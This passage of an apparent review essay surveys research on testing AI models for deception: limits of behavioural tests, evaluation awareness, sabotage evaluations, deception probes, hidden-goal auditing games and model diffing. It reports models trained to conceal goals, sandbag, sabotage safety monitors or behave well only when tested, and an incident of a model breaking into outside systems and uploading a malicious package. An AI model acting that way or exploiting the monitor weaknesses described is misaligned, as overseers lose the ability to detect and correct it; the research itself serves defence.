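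These figures are for the probability of one fixed sentence per topic. This probability takes a single pass through the model to compute, but it excludes every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled answers and searched them for a key term, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But sampling takes a lot of compute and may find nothing. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe output with a probability of one in a million, which ten samples per prompt will almost certainly miss.

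Angell and colleagues reduce this cost by sampling from an altered copy of the model. They change its activations to make harmful answers likelier, then weight each harmful answer y by

Pr[y from the original model] / Pr[y from the altered copy].

The weighted average estimates the original model's elicitation probability with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but the method requires access to the weights. Forecasts based on these estimates accurately predicted the worst case on unseen queries, though the test was fairly easy. A random split put 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests in the evaluation set and 70% in the deployment set. The deployment set was therefore little more than twice as large as the evaluation set, and many of its queries probably closely resembled evaluation queries.

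*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a harder test, which used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

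They also explain where such errors come from. Random variation in the highest test scores usually pushes the forecast up, which may be why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk in only a third of cases. If the tail curves, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the deployment contains a rare, dangerous kind of query that the test lacks, the forecast tends to be too low, because the line describes only the other kinds.

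Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. They argue that if a model's scores on common inputs are a poor guide to its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can succeed. They propose training the model until the forecast fits, which cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in this example. This training needs examples of the rare attacks and a safeguard. Without the safeguard, the forecast improved but the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

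Jones and colleagues did not claim to solve this problem. They assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and their simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. I think the method is useful for predicting how well a known kind of attack will work when people try it many more times, but it is weak evidence about kinds of attack missing from the test.

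### Failures that a sample can miss

Sampling works best for failures that are fairly frequent and spread over ordinary inputs. Calculator hacking was frequent enough that a representative sample of 20,000 replies would almost certainly contain a case. Rarer failures need larger samples, which soon become impractically large. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million would probably miss.

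Random sampling can miss failures concentrated on a few unusual inputs. Wu and colleagues show that it can establish a model's average performance on a given distribution, whatever the model's internal structure, but that black-box tests generally cannot establish that the model is correct on every input. They prove this for Boolean circuits, which are simple networks of logic gates. A tester may need on the order of 2^n/M queries to distinguish a circuit that is right on all 2^n inputs of n bits from one that is wrong on M of them, even if the tester can choose each query after seeing the previous answers.

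The toy program with one bad string is an example of this failure. If ordinary users never type "qzvhtmwk", 3 million clean tests on ordinary inputs give a correct ceiling of one in a million on the failure rate in ordinary use. That ceiling stops applying once someone who knows the string starts typing it, even though the program has not changed.

Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up. Kaur considers a search that finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. About 4,400 prompts without a failure would give equally strong evidence that a model fails 0.05% of the time rather than 0.1%. However, testers can learn the 90% figure only by trying the search on models known to be unsafe, and the figure applies to a new model only if that model's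 flaws are as easy to find.

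## Why passing tests does not rule out a deceptive disposition

Even a good search for failures covers only the conditions that the searchers create. Deception is hard to rule out this way because a model might mislead people only when nobody is checking, and so behave honestly during tests.

A claim about a model's disposition is a claim about what the model would do under certain conditions. For example, a model might be disposed to mislead its developer whenever it had a lot to gain and was sure nobody would find out, even if it has never had the opportunity. Anyone making such a claim has to state the conditions, because almost any model will mislead someone if it is told to play a liar.

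Small changes in test conditions can greatly change a model's behavior. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of safety papers, mentions an experiment in which one change to the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools, moved the rate of scheming from 0% to 59%. A tester who had tried only the first version would have accurately reported no scheming.

### What a finite test can identify

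The proof by Santos-Grueiro that behavioural tests cannot identify alignment starts with an evaluation regime E. This is a test protocol that covers a finite set H_E of interaction histories. A hypothesis θ about the model fixes how it behaves in every possible history, including those that nobody will test. It does this through a policy,

π_θ(a | h, z),

which is the probability of action a given the history h and a signal z. The signal is anything the model can observe that correlates with being in a test, such as a standard safety preamble or the formatting of a benchmark.

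Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under E if they give every possible set of test data D the same probability:

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for all D.

The indistinguishability set contains every hypothesis that matches the true one in this way.

The theorem assumes that the test covers finitely many histories, that policies can depend on z, and that two hypotheses exist whose policies agree throughout the test but differ outside it. Every test transcript is then equally likely under both hypotheses, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's replies. The tester's messages have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, and so do the replies, since the policies agree throughout the test. No analysis of the data can therefore do better than guessing between the two. The test can identify the set of hypotheses whose policies agree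 throughout it, but not which member of that set is true.

The theorem's last assumption already contains most of its conclusion, so the result is less surprising than it may sound. It is useful mainly because it shows that more testing of the same kind will not help rule out a deceptive disposition. A larger sample with no failures lowers the upper bound on the failure rate, but it does not shrink the indistinguishability set if the extra data come from the same recognisable test.

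Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always line the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, and the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the risky one 0.008%. In use, those rates rose to 0.024% and 48.4%.

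The paper also limits how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ. Let R stand for whether the model is in a test or in use, with each equally likely, and let I(Z; R) be the information about R in what the model observes, measured in nats. Then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)),

where V is the largest possible difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action. If the model's observations contain no information about R, its behaviour cannot differ. But 0.02 nats already allow a difference of 20 percentage points. If the model can always tell which setting it is in, I(Z; R) is about 0.69 nats and the formula sets no limit at all. This is the mathematical case for realistic tests, and it also shows how little a test has to give away.

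### A model with a switch

To show that language models can behave like this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to print a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. It printed the right label for every new user prompt tested, under both sets of instructions.

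Santos-Grueiro then reworded the instructions while keeping their meaning. Over 2,880 cases, half meant as evaluation and half as deployment, the model printed the right label only 459 times (15.9%), a drop of about 84 percentage points. Two thirds of the outputs contained neither label, and all but one of the rest were refusals. A tester who reworded the instructions would therefore have noticed something odd, but would almost never have seen the model's other behaviour.

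One objection is that training favours simple solutions, so it would not produce a model with such a switch. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary fine-tuning easily produced this one. The result shows that such models can arise, but the training data rewarded the switch directly, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often a switch appears when nobody trains for it.

Santos-Grueiro does not claim that tests are useless or that good behaviour implies deception. The theorem would not apply to models too simple to respond to context. It also covers models with no strategy, such as one that has come to rely on a cue and fails without it. The cue in the experiment was an explicit announcement of the evaluation, while real cues are likely to be subtler.

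### Tests still shift probabilities

Passing tests can be good evidence that a model is well behaved without proving it. Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a model is well behaved, a 9% chance that it misbehaves openly and a 1% chance that it misbehaves only outside tests, and that the tests would catch 95% of models that misbehave openly. After a clean result, these probabilities become about 98.4%, 0.5% and 1.1%. The chance that the model misbehaves has fallen from 10% to 1.6%, so the tests were worth running.

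After a clean test result, more than two thirds of the remaining risk is that the model is concealing something. Concealment is still one ninetieth as likely as good behaviour, and a million more tests of the same kind would not change that ratio. A more suspicious developer might start with a 60% chance of good behaviour, a 10% chance of open misbehaviour and a 30% chance of concealment. The same clean result would leave that developer with a 33% chance of concealment.

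So a lot depends on how likely concealment was before testing, and the tests cannot settle that. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to think it unlikely in current models. In its experiments, training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning usually affected their other behaviour in nearly the same way as training on true reasoning. The post suggests that general deception may require agency, lasting private information and a record of successful concealment. Agents that work for days and keep their own notes may come closer to meeting those conditions.

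Developers do state how confident they are about a model's goals. Anthropic wrote in a risk report that it was "moderately confident" that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. It did not consider its general reassurances sufficient on their own, and also analysed specific ways the model might do damage.

### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness means that a model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. The model has to recognise the test and change its behaviour in response. Researchers have measured recognition much better than its effects on behaviour.

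*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models up to five questions about each of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. One question was whether the user wanted a useful answer or wanted to measure the model. Each transcript's score was the share of a model's answers that pointed to an evaluation. A model's AUROC is the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones, so models released since then may well do better still.

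These figures depend on details of the method. Questions that worked well for one model could work poorly for another, and using a fixed set of questions understated recognition by up to 0.08. Every model that judged the transcripts also rated those written by Claude models as more like real use. Differences between writers explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real transcripts. Regenerating up to nine of the final messages with the model under test did not remove this effect.

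A more basic problem is that the method relies on the model answering honestly. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. But a deceptive model could hide its recognition by giving wrong answers, so a low score, like a passed test, does not rule out deception.

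Researchers also count how often models mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic saw this rate rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such counts are lower bounds, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for test recognition there instead of asking the model, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. Li and colleagues also cite several experiments in which changing the activations related to test recognition changed safety-relevant behaviour, which is direct evidence that some models act on what they recognise.

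### UK AISI's tests for research sabotage

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to make their tests harder to recognise as tests. They imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as it might run inside an AI company. They copied its tools and the way it manages its context, and used a second model to play the user and make up the results of the tool calls.

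To check how realistic their simulation was, Souly and colleagues showed models pairs of transcripts, one from real coding work at UK AISI and one from similar tasks in the simulation. The best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But when the simulated tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, every model they checked rated them as more test-like than the real work. The models often cited the high stakes, which suggests that a realistic environment doesn't hide that a task is unusual. Souly and colleagues point out that this suspicion would matter less if models met the same tasks in real use, because they would be just as suspicious there.

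In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 acted as research assistants. Their tasks included reducing a model's self-preservation and changing its values, and sometimes that model was the assistant itself. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged runs and judged each of those to be a false alarm, so the study found no confirmed sabotage. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, but did so openly.

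This is reasonable evidence that a model doesn't quietly sabotage safety research whenever it objects to the work but, as UK AISI acknowledges, much weaker evidence that it wouldn't do so when confident of success. With reasoning switched on, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned in 17.1% of cases that it might be in a test, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the testers could not see its reasoning. A clean result could also partly reflect sabotage that the grader missed, because Souly and colleagues had no confirmed cases to tune it on.

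UK AISI has since tested four later Claude models. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues) again found no unprompted sabotage. It also added a test that places the model partway through an act of sabotage, a situation an ordinary test might never reach, to see whether it will continue.

*Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), an outside review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

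### Deception probes

Two models that give the same answers may compute them differently, so Santos-Grueiro recommends examining activations as well as outputs. Deception probes do this. To train one, researchers collect statements that a model made honestly and statements that it made while lying, and record its activations h on each. The simplest probe computes

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

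and training chooses the numbers w and b so that the score is close to 1 for lies and close to 0 for honest statements.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a widely used deception probe in 2025. Its training data paired factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive. The probe averages its score over the tokens of a reply and flags the reply if the average is above a threshold. Researchers set the threshold so that the probe flags only about 1% of ordinary replies.

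A probe gives each input a score. A high score means that the model's activations resemble those on the training lies, which may have shared features other than being lies. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes of this type often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, reports that each of five linear probes gave significantly inverted results on at least one new dataset, tending to score honest responses higher than lies.

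Calling a model honest is a claim about many inputs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats honesty as a rate, which it measures by asking models what they believe and then pressuring them to say otherwise. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. To estimate such a rate with a probe, let r be the share of replies that are lies, t the share of lies that the probe flags, and a the share of honest replies that it flags by mistake. The share of all replies that it flags is then

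f = r·t + (1 − r)·a, so r = (f − a) / (t − a).

Researchers can use ordinary replies to measure how often a probe for lying flags honest replies, but they need real lies to measure how often it flags lies. Suppose the probe flags 1% of honest replies and 1% of all the model's replies. If it catches most lies, the model almost never lies. But if it can't distinguish this model's lies from honest replies, and so flags only 1% of them too, it would flag 1% of all replies however often the model lied.

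### The shortage of known lies

Nobody has a collection of lies told by a highly capable model with a hidden goal of its own, so researchers study models that they have told or trained to lie. In 2024, Anthropic found that simple probes could detect when models with implanted backdoors were about to misbehave, but left open whether the probes would detect deception that arose naturally.

Even when a model has been trained to lie, it is hard to verify that it is lying. A statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, and a model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial or may be repeating it by reflex. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found limited evidence of the supposed beliefs in most existing model organisms. They trained 13 new ones and checked their chains of thought for the beliefs. One believed that the user was a woman and used feminine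 grammar when translating her words into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked.

They then compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest statements, for which guessing gives 0.5. These are the medians:

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
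| Classifier using yes/no answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the problem was the threshold. Apollo's probe still ranked trained lies above honest statements 75% of the time, but a threshold set on ordinary replies no longer separated them. Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in Apollo's released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

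A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That comparison was somewhat biased in its favour, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that showed up in the chain of thought. This kind of bias is hard to avoid, because researchers must detect a lie by some other method before they can label it, so the test excludes lies that no method can detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, although they may be useful as one part of an audit.

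Asking a model whether it has lied can work surprisingly well. In *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers compared lie-detection methods in five settings and found that simple ones did best. Asking models separately whether their own statements were lies gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. General honesty training raised the models' honesty from 27% to 65%. Cooney and colleagues report that probes like Apollo's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same study. But asking works only if a model that has just lied will admit it, and a model concealing a goal might not.

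Training models to answer this question better has had limited success. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. About a quarter of their labels changed when a second model checked them, so some of the detectors' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

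The strongest results for probes come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which used larger probes trained on up to 152,980 transcripts. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a goal, but only one had been trained to have it. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts looked alike, so no monitor that reads only the text could tell the lies from the honest denials. A probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

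The AUROC was above 0.9 for five of eight models with implanted goals, but only 0.63 for one trained to underperform in maths. Asking the models about their truthfulness and comparing the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no" did about as well overall.

One of the eight models steered business customers towards a particular cloud provider and denied it when asked. The probe caught 94% of these denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the instructions said that the user was on the free tier, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials that it had the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting, in which case its denials would not be lies. An auditor who had tested only the free tier would have found neither the steering nor any sign of deception in the activations.

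## Looking for hidden goals by auditing a model

The model that steered customers towards one cloud provider did so because researchers had trained it to. An auditor who saw only its recommendations could explain them in other ways. The provider might have suited those customers best, or its name might have been unusually common in the training text. All these explanations fit the recommendations so far, but they predict different ones in other cases. A model promoting the provider, unlike one giving its best advice, should recommend it even to a customer whose needs clearly favour a competitor.

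In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues define a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including ones absent from its training. This is a population-level claim, so the main evidence for a hypothesis about a model's goal is that it correctly predicts what the model will do in new situations, especially where rival hypotheses predict something else.

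### Testing a goal by changing beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested one such hypothesis, that OpenAI's o3 had come to do whatever it believed was rewarded by the grader that scores a model's outputs during training. If so, changing o3's belief about what the grader rewards should change its behaviour.

They trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and a developer that prefers ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure was

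grader gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions) − rate(developer prefers comprehensions),

where each rate is how often that copy used comprehensions instead of for-loops. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the developer has a negative gap. If reading about comprehensions simply makes a model write more of them, the gap stays near zero, because both copies read about them.

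The gap grew during an o3 training run that included no safety training, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty in the same way. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it later needed to finish its task. Whether a late version of the model kept its promise depended heavily on which behaviour the grader rewards according to the documents.

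### The 2025 auditing game

Unlike Højmark and colleagues, auditors usually don't know which goal they are looking for. Anthropic's auditing game of March 2025 tested whether auditors could find a goal without being told what it was. Marks and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a goal that involves reward models, which score answers during training in place of human judges. They made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained Haiku on invented articles, memos and paper abstracts describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide this when questioned.

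Training rewarded exploiting those 47 errors, but the model also began to exploit the other five. It exploited new errors described in a news article in the prompt too, and did so more often than it followed preferences that similar articles attributed to groups such as mathematicians. Versions that had never seen the invented documents generalised much less. The hypothesis that the model does whatever it believes reward models like predicted all of these results, unlike the hypothesis that it had only learned 47 separate habits.

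Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. They had to explain why it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list any other behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to attribute this odd behaviour to reward-model errors and find more than 90% of them. The table shows how many hours a team took to discover that the model had learned about these errors.

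| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Inputs and outputs only | Not found after 14+ | 70+ |

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into features like those in attribution graphs. A researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and found that the sentence activated a feature for reward-model errors. The texts that activated this feature included the invented documents, which made up about one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts the teams received. Team 2 also used features to find these documents, but by a longer route.

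Team 3 never used the weights. It began the model's replies with phrases such as "I should remember not to mention" and sampled hundreds of continuations, some of which mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when it happened to find one of the documents by searching for a fictional person's name that the model had produced.

All three winning teams therefore found a text that described the errors. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with the data, since a real goal might come from diffuse influences that no document describes. They also found that an ordinary search of the data by meaning, using some of the same prompts, would have turned up the documents without a sparse autoencoder.

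Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours. It could have won in principle, because the model would list all 52 errors if asked about the Oxford study. But without the training data, the team could not rule out that the model had learned each odd behaviour separately. The other teams could see that the data contained no examples of some of those behaviours.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it. The rebuilt model also exploited errors that were held out of its training. The goal generalised less well when they trained the model only on high-scoring answers than when they trained it on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, so a model can learn the rewarded behaviours without fully acquiring the goal.

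Asking the original game's model to continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour revealed something about the errors in 11.4% of samples, but this almost never worked on the replica. One feature was active both when the replica exploited an error and when it read the invented documents, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The team did not run an auditing game, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have noticed that feature.

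### AuditBench

Testing on one model can't establish which auditing methods work in general, but AuditBench allows a broader comparison with 56 models that have implanted behaviours. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of how it was implanted and how the model was trained not to confess it. The behaviours include favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, trying to make users emotionally attached, and hard-coding the answers to software tests. Many are closer to habits than to goals, so an auditor who identifies one has done less than an auditor who shows that a single aim lies behind many behaviours.

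Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models to conceal their behaviour by having an automated questioner provoke confessions and a second model rewrite those answers without the confessions. Some models then learned only from the rewritten answers. Others learned through KTO, which also penalises the original confessions. Before this training, models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models that had learned it from example conversations confessed on about 9%. After KTO, those rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

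The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the model, uses whatever tool it has, and stops after writing 25,000 tokens. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if another model judges any of them correct. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

The best tools prompt the model outside its usual role. Text completion has the model continue raw text with no chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the start of its reply. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. Petri is a separate program that stages test conversations. Honesty steering changes the model's activations to make it more honest.

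| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

User sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation, shows how such a tool can help. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, so an agent that never mentions Anthropic sees nothing odd. With user sampling, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models without KTO.

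How a model was trained affected the agent's success at least as much as the tool did. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models without KTO and 22.2% of the time on conversation-trained models with it. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the easier group. On the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse than chat. White-box tools helped somewhat on document-trained models without KTO but lowered average success on the models with KTO.

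A tool can produce good evidence and still not help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Agents that could use plain text completion did not try it in two thirds of runs. Agents with Petri's summaries tested the model themselves about a third as often as agents without them, and spent much of that effort on ideas from the summaries. Honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, which sent agents after false leads. For a model that hard-codes test answers, a sparse autoencoder found relevant features, for the formats of programming contests, but the agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding.

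### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Auditors who have the model from before its last round of training can look for what changed, which is called model diffing. (Comparing weights can also help to locate a backdoor's trigger.) Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two versions give to each possible next token v after a text x:

Δ_v(x) = score_new(v | x) − score_old(v | x).

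They do this at the first 30 positions of about 1,000 ordinary web texts, record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count how often each token appears. On the replica from the auditing game, the most frequent tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "aluminum", and the list pointed to at least a third of the 52 errors. Several of the top tokens were forms of "AI", the theme all the errors share.

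This method needs only the models' scores, not their weights. But an auditor can learn from a word such as "chocolate" only where to look, not what the model does there. Kocher and colleagues could match words to errors because they had the list of errors. The results also depend on the texts. Colour words appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text, and one of the errors is that reward models supposedly prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word.

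A white-box method works on the change in the weights directly. Any matrix of changes ΔW can be written as a sum of simple patterns, strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each σ is the strength of a pattern and u and v are the directions it connects. In the AuditBench model that *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* examines most closely, one pattern dominates most of the matrices. The method keeps only that pattern, adds it to the original model and asks the result about its quirks. The idea is that the strongest pattern carries the hidden behaviour and weaker ones carry the training to conceal it. The post presents this as speculation, and its results are consistent with it without confirming it.

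The method succeeded on 85 to 98% of attempts with document-trained models, but on only 18 to 38% with conversation-trained ones, close to the baseline. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports the same split, along with a black-box method that performs about as well by amplifying differences in the scores. One likely reason is that conversation-trained models seldom revealed their hidden behavior even before they learned to conceal it, so removing the concealment helps little.

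In the auditing-game model, which has many behaviours, the strongest pattern alone revealed none of the 52 errors. Keeping two or three patterns revealed three errors, and with three patterns the investigating agent began to suspect reward models. A goal that formed over a long training run might be spread even more widely, and the auditor might have no earlier version of the model without it.

### Training models to disclose their goals

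Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train models to describe what they have learned. They made several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a different known behaviour, and trained one small set of extra weights A that makes every copy report its own. If M is the original model, Δᵢ the change that gave copy i its behaviour, and y a correct description in answer to question x, then A minimises the average of

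−log Pr[y | x; M + Δᵢ + A].

Every copy has the same A, so when two copies answer the same question differently, the difference comes from Δᵢ. The answers are therefore evidence about the weights, although they can be wrong. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) had tried a similar idea on a smaller range of behaviours.

With this adapter, the agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, against 53% for the next-best tool in that comparison. AuditBench later reported 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so little of this lead appears to remain. The adapter also falsely claimed that models were underperforming on purpose in 15.8% of responses from models with no such behaviour. It was weaker on behaviours that were already in the original model when A was trained. It reported two of these in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when they were added afterwards.

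With the adapter, 100 questions to the auditing-game model revealed 16 of the 52 errors, compared with two without it. The answers described some of the model's habits, but none stated the goal that connected them, which was to please reward models.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) train for candour more generally. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave it secret tasks, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep them confidential. The trained model admitted to having a secret task almost every time, and falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret tasks caught with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98, while the model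 without this training scored 0. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

However, the secret tasks were in the prompt, so the model only had to reveal something it had just read. Revealing an aim learned in training is harder if the model has never seen that aim in words. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter failed to name the goal, which suggests that this difficulty is real.

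### What a clean audit is worth

A successful audit finds specific cases that support a hypothesis about a model, and other people can examine those cases without trusting the audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. In one test conversation, a saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, and its "fix" made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists. Another saboteur wrote explicitly in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

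A human researcher who reviewed the automated agent's test conversations sorted all five models correctly within two hours. Working alone, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had noticed the incriminating conversations individually, but they didn't show up in its averages or its summary.

An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Let q be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a hidden goal, and d the share of such models that the audit catches. If the audit never accuses an innocent model, then after a clean result

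Pr[hidden goal] = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q).

If q is 10%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6% when d is 95%, but only to 8.2% when d is 20%. As with a search for failures, auditors can measure d only on models already known to be flawed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* lists this problem, which it calls validation, as one of two major challenges for alignment audits.

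Three successes out of three do not establish a high d, because an audit that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row 5% of the time. The result also applies only to saboteurs that don't try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing saboteurs that are subtler, that are trained to conceal their aims, or that recognise an audit and behave well during it.

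AuditBench has more models, but its success rates are not values of d. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, and the agent is told this and has to make ten guesses. It would also make ten guesses about a model without one. Deciding whether a model has a hidden behaviour is a different task and can be hard. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors in a game about sandbagging classified only one of five models correctly.

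A real audit has since missed severe misalignment. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises that should have had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned exercise, so the cause was not a hidden goal, but it found recklessness and biased reasoning about whether the targets were real. Its pre-release audit had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The auditors had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

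### Implanted and natural goals

Implanted goals may be easier to find than natural ones, in which case detection rates measured on them overstate how often audits would find natural goals. Training a model on one narrow topic leaves clear traces, and Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that this makes such models unrealistic tests. Mixing ordinary text into the training data makes the traces fainter. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose flaws emerged more diffusely.

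Implanted goals could also be harder to find, because the makers of these test models deliberately trained them to deny their goals. Developers are unlikely to train a model to deny a goal they don't know about, and Marks and colleagues concede that this training may be unrealistic. An implanted behaviour may also fail to take hold as intended. When agents that compare two models missed one implanted secret, *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* attributed the miss to the test model rather than the agents.

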